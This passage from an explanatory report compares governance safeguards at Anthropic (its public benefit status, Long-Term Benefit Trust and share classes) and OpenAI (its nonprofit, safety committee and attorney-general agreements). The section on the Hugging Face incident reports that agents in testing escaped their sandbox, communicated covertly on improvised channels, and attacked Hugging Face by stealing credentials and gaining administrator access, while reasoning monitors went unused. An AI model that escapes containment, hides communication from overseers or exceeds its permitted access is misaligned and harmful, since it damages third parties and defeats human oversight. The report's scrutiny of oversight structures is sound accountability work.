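Critics answer that this permission commits directors to very little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. PBC law allows him to keep that promise but would also let the board abandon it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether AI companies would rethink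 their guardrails as competition grows, including from open Chinese models.

Much of the pressure on Anthropic also comes from parties that PBC law does not affect, such as its suppliers. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could probably afford a delay of several months. But it will need enormous revenue to pay for the rest, and its suppliers can enforce their contracts regardless of its public benefit purpose.

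A company that wanted to give up some of this freedom could write a specific safety rule into its charter. The directors would then need a shareholder vote to change the rule, and a shareholder could ask a court to stop them from breaking it. The statute also lets a charter require public reports and outside certification. OpenAI has accepted a stricter duty for its directors on safety questions than the statute imposes.

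Anthropic concluded in 2023 that PBC status was not enough. It wrote that the form legally allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to do so. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide that accountability and incentive.

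## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Public benefit corporation law lets Anthropic's directors put safety ahead of profit, but under that law alone, shareholders choose the directors and can sue them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect and remove a majority of its directors, though they need a board committee's consent for one of those seats. The trustees cannot make the directors' decisions for them.

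### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs or benefits of a deal for people who had no part in it. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but people whom one of its models might harm usually can't. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size before laws and social norms had adapted, so it wanted most of its directors to answer to someone besides investors. It intended the trust for extreme events, when leaders might be tempted to prioritize being first to market over checking a model for catastrophic risks, and did not expect it to intervene in everyday business.

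An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for a 2021 funding round, and the present trust dates from 2023. Delaware law allows it to be a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people. Its purpose is the same as the company's, so the trustees must consider investors' financial interests as well as the public's, and cannot treat safety as the only thing that matters.

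Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect it, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, the right to sue belongs instead to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees were too timid in checking Anthropic, only the company and those stockholders could sue them.

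### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; and Zach Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures, a group of charitable projects.

The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and that they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a trustee. The 2023 terms also required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

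Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. By October 2025 the trustees were Bahl, Robinson, Shah and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined later. Shah chairs the trust. One of its five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

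### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trust owns one Class T share. The share pays nothing and the trustees can't sell it, but it lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, known as the Class T directors. The board appoints the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

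Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the remaining director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. According to the article, the founders will probably control that committee. The director in this shared seat can therefore decide any vote in which the trust's three directors oppose the shareholders' three.

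Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's control therefore allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

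### What the trust cannot do

The trust has no vote on most matters that go to shareholders. It doesn't run the company or set its strategy, and Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, describes its role as appointing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further and says the trust can stop company decisions, but under the powers described in the registration statement, it could do so only by electing directors who vote to stop them.

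The Responsible Scaling Policy adds slightly to the trust's power by giving it a say over some Risk Reports. Anthropic would violate the policy if it released a model after the trustees had refused a required approval, but the board can change the policy even if the trustees object.

The company must also notify the trust before taking certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the charter in force before the listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Neither example covers an ordinary release to customers. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice of a transfer of half the voting power. The trustees could use that time to urge their directors to object, but the notice doesn't give them a veto.

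Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. The amended versions added figures for who would own what.

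| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | The same as Class A |
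| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent, but both hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. These shares generally become Class A shares if the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and their contracts give them other ways to apply pressure, although Zinner found no evidence that they had done so.

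### What the listing changed

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. Under the new charter, a general vote fills all three seats. The founders have a majority in that vote, so outside investors can no longer fill a seat on their own. The trust kept its four seats, but the condition on the fourth may be new, since loops's description of the earlier charter doesn't mention it.

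Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, including the extra shares available to the underwriters (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares have only about 6 percent of the general vote, a rough estimate based on about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, of which Amazon and Google hold 28 percent without votes.

Funding rounds had reduced the founders' stake to a small minority. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for all seven founders, including some stock options, or roughly 13 percent of the company. The Class F share still gives them control, and its 50.1 percent stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. The filing justifies this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

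Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him. Some decisions require more than a simple majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in proportion to the Class A shareholders' votes.

The founders' control ends some time after most of them have left. Libnanews reports that the process begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The article's Italian version, *Antropico*, says it begins when the number falls to three. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking back the Class F share without payment, so the remaining founders would keep control for about a year and a half after the number first fell. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the arrangement.

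After that, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the three seats that the founders now control. The trust would keep its rights if the Class T share still existed. The Standard reports that the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms. Only one group would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks the most important decisions about advanced AI will come well before then.

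### Who can change or dissolve the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe for an experimental structure, while Fortune (2026) calls it a "kill switch". Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew.

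Before November 2025, stockholders needed 75 percent of the relevant voting power, according to a wiki entry on the trust. Alternatively, they could use majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

The charter protects the trust better. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. He concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public when he wrote in early October. His reading is hard to reconcile with Morley and colleagues' account, in which the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment process, unless Anthropic has since changed the charter.

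Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders could not reach the old 75 percent threshold alone. The Class F share gives them 50.1 percent of the general vote. Excluding Amazon's and Google's shares, at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares remain, and the founders' 1.7 billion are about 18 percent of those. That adds 9 points, for a total of about 59 percent.

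To reach 75 percent, the founders would need 16 of the 41 percentage points that other shareholders hold, or about 39 percent of those shareholders' votes. If the threshold had risen to 85 percent, they would need 63 percent. Some employees own Class A shares, but they would need to own a great many to close either gap.

Class E stock could make the trust easier to change. It gives employees votes on limited matters, and Mowshowitz says those votes are nearly proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Changing the trust may be one of those matters. If the rules now require separate majorities of Class F and Class E, much as the older route did with founders' and preferred stock, four founders and a majority of the employees' votes could be enough to change it. Outside investors could not then protect the trust.

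Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, partly because it would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that gives employees votes but no money. But it depends on the current threshold and on how many votes Class E carries. The estimate above shows only that the founders would need help.

Anthropic has also made provisions for the Class T share ceasing to exist. According to the filing, as quoted in The Standard, such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If that happened, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but nobody independent of the shareholders would choose them.

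### If the trustees thought a release was unsafe

If management planned to release a model in four weeks and the trustees thought the model could help people build biological weapons, the trustees would have to act in several steps.

1. The trustees have to learn about the danger. They might hear of it from a Risk Report, a request for information or a worried employee. Risk Reports can be up to six months apart, so trustees who waited for the next one might miss the release.
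2. They take their objection to the board, which could meet within days. If four directors agree with them, the board can order management to wait.
3. If the board sides with management, the trustees can vote to replace their directors. Three trustees would have to agree, whether the trust had four members or five. They could remove three directors by themselves but would need the nominating committee's consent to remove the fourth.
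4. They have to find replacements. This might take a few days if they had candidates ready, and months if they didn't. New directors would also need time to study the model, since the law protects only an informed decision.
5. The new board votes. If the three new directors oppose the release and the three that shareholders elected support it, the director in the shared seat decides. A majority against the release could stop it and, if management resisted, replace the chief executive.

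If everything were ready, the trustees might finish within the four weeks. If they had to search for directors, the model would probably go on sale before they finished. The board could still withdraw it, because customers use Claude through Anthropic's systems and don't have the weights, but that would not undo any harm already done. The trustees would have more time with some releases, such as the Mythos-class models that Anthropic held back for months.

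The trustees may never need to go past the second step, because a director who knows they can remove him has a reason to take their objection seriously. But the director in the shared seat has less reason to, since the trustees can't remove him on their own, and his is the vote they would most need. If Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, management could also respond to a threat against the board by threatening to change the trust, although organizing that vote would take time too.

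### How the trust has used its powers

The trust's most visible acts have been appointments to Anthropic's board. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, also hold seats filled by the trust. Anthropic didn't say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

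By February 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats, well within the four years Anthropic had allowed in 2023. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and loops reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. Throughout that period, directors elected by the trust held three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force generally let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei and the two other directors elected by shareholders could have won any vote that split the two groups.

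The trust may have had good reasons for the delay, such as the difficulty of finding someone without a conflict of interest. But it did not use its right to a board majority while Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and prepared its stock market listing, when a majority would have been useful.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director or stopping a release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and what the trustees advised is not public. The board that approved the change included at least two directors elected by the trust, Kreps and Hastings, but how they voted is unknown. The trustees may have supported the new policy, objected privately or been persuaded by Anthropic's reasons.

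### Does independence make the trust effective?

The Trust's designers wanted some of the people overseeing Anthropic to have nothing to gain from its share price. Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a delayed release cut the price by a tenth, he would lose about $2 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. Much of his loss would fall on charity, because the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Companies often pay directors in stock too, which gives them a personal interest in the price. Trustees without that interest can judge whether it is affecting the board's decisions.

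People with no money at stake may also pay less attention. The trustees have had other demanding jobs, and they face no obvious consequences if a seat stays empty for months. Annual terms are meant to keep them attentive, but only the other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term.

Critics object most often to the secrecy around the trust. loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which could restrict whom the trust elects. Bilanz also calls the trust opaque. Some secrecy about the trustees' advice is reasonable, since managers may speak more freely in private. There is much less reason to hide the rules for overruling the trust, because people need to know who can abolish it to judge how independent it is.

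Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports that view. The two original trustees with the clearest backgrounds in AI risk left within a year, and the publicly known later appointees came from foreign policy, law and economics. The directors it has chosen have mostly run large companies. But the trust can ask Anthropic for technical help, and deciding whether to oppose a chief executive takes judgment and courage as well as technical knowledge. Narasimhan also comes from an industry that must show regulators its products are safe before selling them. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

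The founders' influence is a harder objection to answer. They hold a majority of the general vote, sit on the board, and can affect who fills the trust's fourth seat. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. Supporters can reply that the founders left OpenAI partly over safety and may be more cautious than ordinary investors. That is a good reason to prefer the founders to a hostile buyer, but the trust was supposed to protect the public even if the founders were wrong.

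Anthropic has reassured both investors and the public about the trust. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The trust had not yet elected any directors. It now fills four seats, and those four directors could dismiss the chief executive if they all agreed. The trust was meant to have this kind of power, which investors had feared.

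## What power do OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee have?

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, it had more legal power over its company than Anthropic's trust has ever had, but Altman was chief executive again within five days. When OpenAI later changed its structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms they can enforce. The nonprofit that started OpenAI still appoints the company's directors, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop a model's release.

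### The capped-profit company and the firing of Sam Altman

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit company that could take money from investors but capped their returns, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept full control of the company's management, as Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a letter to the two attorneys general. Under the operating agreement that investors accepted, the mission and OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI had also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

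On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put at risk. The board reinstated Altman, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

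Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to fire Sam Altman. But they could not make OpenAI's staff stay, and without them the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

Altman's dismissal is an imperfect guide to what would happen if the nonprofit stopped a dangerous release. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the board acted because of a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about product safety. A board that halted a model's release could give a clear reason, and many employees might agree with it. They would also find a delay easier to accept than the loss of a chief executive they supported.

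### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run its business while the nonprofit spent money on health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. After pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

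The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, now called OpenAI Group PBC. It chooses the company's directors and has a veto over safety and security matters, but it no longer manages the business or has the right to govern AGI. The profit caps are also gone. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

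The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the nonprofit toward speed when caution would serve the public better. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, which weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

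The attorneys general could demand concessions because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, and Delaware obtained very similar terms.

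Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, including replacements for any who are removed. The nonprofit can remove directors, and so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have taken about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes when the deal closed. The nonprofit's stake shrinks as the company issues shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced it to about 22 percent, in which case opponents would need about 86 percent.

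On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could drop a safeguard partly because waiting would cost shareholders money, but OpenAI's directors could not lawfully use that reason.

Directors could still argue that the mission favors speed. A director might honestly believe that an early release would help cure diseases, or that the company needs the revenue to stay influential. OpenAI has also suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The rule excludes only one motive for a risky release, and an outsider would need minutes or messages to show that directors had acted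 on it.

The third major term concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had resigned two weeks earlier. Altman was one of the committee's first members, but that September the board reorganized it without him and put it under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2025 agreements require it to remain a committee of the nonprofit, and require a contract with the company that gives it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

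The safety committee can block a model's release even if the Safety Advisory Group finds the model's safeguards sufficient under the Preparedness Framework and Altman approves the release. The committee does not have to show that anyone misapplied the framework.

The committee's chair may not serve on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings as an observer. Within a year, one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

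### Who can enforce the terms

| Term | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | The nonprofit's board, by a vote; the attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders with a large enough holding; the attorneys general |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, by a vote; the nonprofit, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general |
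| Two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board | The attorneys general |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The attorneys general |

California can take disputes over its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both attorneys general can also act under charity law if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Members of the public can't sue under any of these terms.

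These obligations are binding, unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it can't do that with the agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

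Several of the protections only require the nonprofit to give notice. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, and advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. The attorney general can't veto any of these changes under the agreement, though the notice would give him time to go to court. The agreement sets no fines, and an attorney general who is busy or unsympathetic can ignore a breach.

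### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee has constrained OpenAI comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back.

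Kolter was under oath, and his account describes the committee constraining OpenAI if those models would otherwise have come out sooner. But he didn't name the models, how long the delays were, or what worried the committee. His words would fit a three-day delay to finish a report as well as a three-month one. He also testified in a case where it helped OpenAI to show that the nonprofit was in control. Managers' lack of pushback could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

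### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after Kolter testified. The committee could not have prevented this by halting a release, because the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally. But its wider authority over safety practices in "model development and deployment" did apply. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, as Not For Private Gain summarizes them.

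The trouble began in May, when models in training got out of their restricted environment and onto the internet. From 12 May, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another also exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance, and the tests continued.

On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". This is the most troubling of the known decisions, because staff had identified the source of the warning signs two weeks before the attack.

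On 4 July, the agents overloaded and crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server, which incidentally erased the message board, but did not deal with the behavior that had caused the overload. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

The attack on Hugging Face took place over the weekend of 11 July and involved about 700 agents. They stole credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

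There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the escapes in May, the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, according to Sizov (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article based on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety since the incidents.

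If the committee knew in June and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. If it didn't know, the weakness is in how information reaches it. Under the agreements, Kolter receives the same safety information as the company's board. That right doesn't help when engineers handle a warning without reporting it to the board. A rule requiring staff to tell the committee whenever an agent leaves its test environment would have given it weeks to act.

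Not For Private Gain argues that the incident raises doubts about whether the company is obeying the rule to consider only the mission, and rates the company "potentially noncompliant". But the rule applies to directors, and the known decisions seem to have come from staff. Careless testing doesn't show that a director put profit ahead of safety. Evidence that the board discussed the restart and worried about a launch date would be much more damaging.

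California's lawsuit over the incident names both the nonprofit and the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He could have used the same laws against a company with no nonprofit above it. Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and correct its models' behavior, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

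### Overlapping boards, missing staff and unclear scope

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so if the nonprofit voted on removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the voters would be voting on themselves. As nonprofit directors they owe loyalty to the mission, but when they discuss prices or lobbying as the company's board, they must also weigh shareholders' returns.

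OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that it made the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and commercial success would advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because directors who help run the business know more about it than outsiders who depend on its reports. But Kolter attends the company's meetings as an observer without any duty to shareholders, and OpenAI could let more of the nonprofit's directors do the same.

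Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their appointment to a stock market listing that could come in 2027. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

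A second complaint is that the committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive in September of that year. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and its safety reports run to hundreds of pages, so a committee without staff has to rely on summaries written by the people it oversees.

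Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial comes closest to a reply. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That fairly describes who does the daily work, but it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to check that work. The staff shortage would be easy to fix, since the company has to supply whatever staff the nonprofit's board reasonably decides it needs. If the committee lacks help, it's probably because the board hasn't asked for it.

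Not For Private Gain also objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee may approve or reject. The agreements don't define "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets the phrase or published the September 2024 board resolution that describes the committee's authority. It is unclear, for example, whether OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon needed the committee's approval. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. OpenAI's general answer to critics, in *Built to benefit everyone*, is that the structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

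That claim is hard to assess while the documents remain private. On paper, the committee can stop a particular model within days, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors. But Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, while most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors also sit on its company board and would be reviewing their own decisions.

### Two deadlines in October 2026

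On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed its second director without a seat on the company's board, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the federal body that tests AI models, where he has recused himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

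In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

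*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum". The requirement's wording leaves some doubt about whether he meets it. The California Attorney General's Office required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, someone who was a director then should have left the company's board. OpenAI's own description of the plan had a second director "transition" to the nonprofit alone. If "current" refers to whoever was a director when the first year ended, Christiano qualifies. Delaware asked only that the nonprofit have two such directors, which it now has. Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the two boards from nine people to eight, but adding Christiano left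 it at nine.

The company's first annual report on its mission was also due around the end of October, if the first year began when the restructuring closed. But the agreement requires a report "at least annually" and sets no date for the first, so OpenAI might claim to have until the end of the year. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The group wants OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and whether it would keep its rights after a stock market listing.

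### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a commitment that would require more of the company than any pause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI's stated concern is that a race in the last stages of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

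Suppose Anthropic had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. That would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was likely to get there first and that Anthropic's values and safety practices were good enough. In an August 2026 interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that expects to build AGI first can conclude that nobody else is close to building it "before we do". OpenAI makes these judgments itself, and it has not said how it would carry out the promise.

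An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing could also violate antitrust law, and OpenAI's investors and suppliers signed contracts expecting it to keep selling its products. The promise still has meaning, but to keep it, OpenAI would need to have prepared long before the triggering condition was met.

The attorneys general made the Charter part of their terms. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions". Under the California agreement, the company must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". If the company ignored the promise, an attorney general could argue that it was not using those principles. OpenAI could reply that it had agreed only to publish the text. According to Not For Private Gain, the commitment would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation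 to be legally binding, and it isn't there. The Charter is also not on the list of documents that the company can amend only with the nonprofit's written approval.

The Charter makes the larger claim that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) groups it with similar statements by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Under the 2025 structure, the claim is fairly accurate for the nonprofit's directors, but it holds for the company's directors only in decisions about safety and security.

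### The removal of "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission each year in a public tax filing. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it shortened this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had changed the statement six times in nine years.

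Critics saw the removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing as a sign of changed priorities. The change has little legal effect, because the certificate of incorporation sets the nonprofit's purpose and the filing only summarizes it. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The shorter wording also matches what OpenAI's Charter has said since 2018, so the company may have just been making its documents consistent.

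The mission's wording matters more at OpenAI than elsewhere, though, because its directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. A director who wanted to release a risky model could point out that the short version mentions benefits but not safety. Another who wanted to wait could reply that a catastrophe benefits nobody, and cite the longer description that Delaware relied on when it allowed the restructuring.
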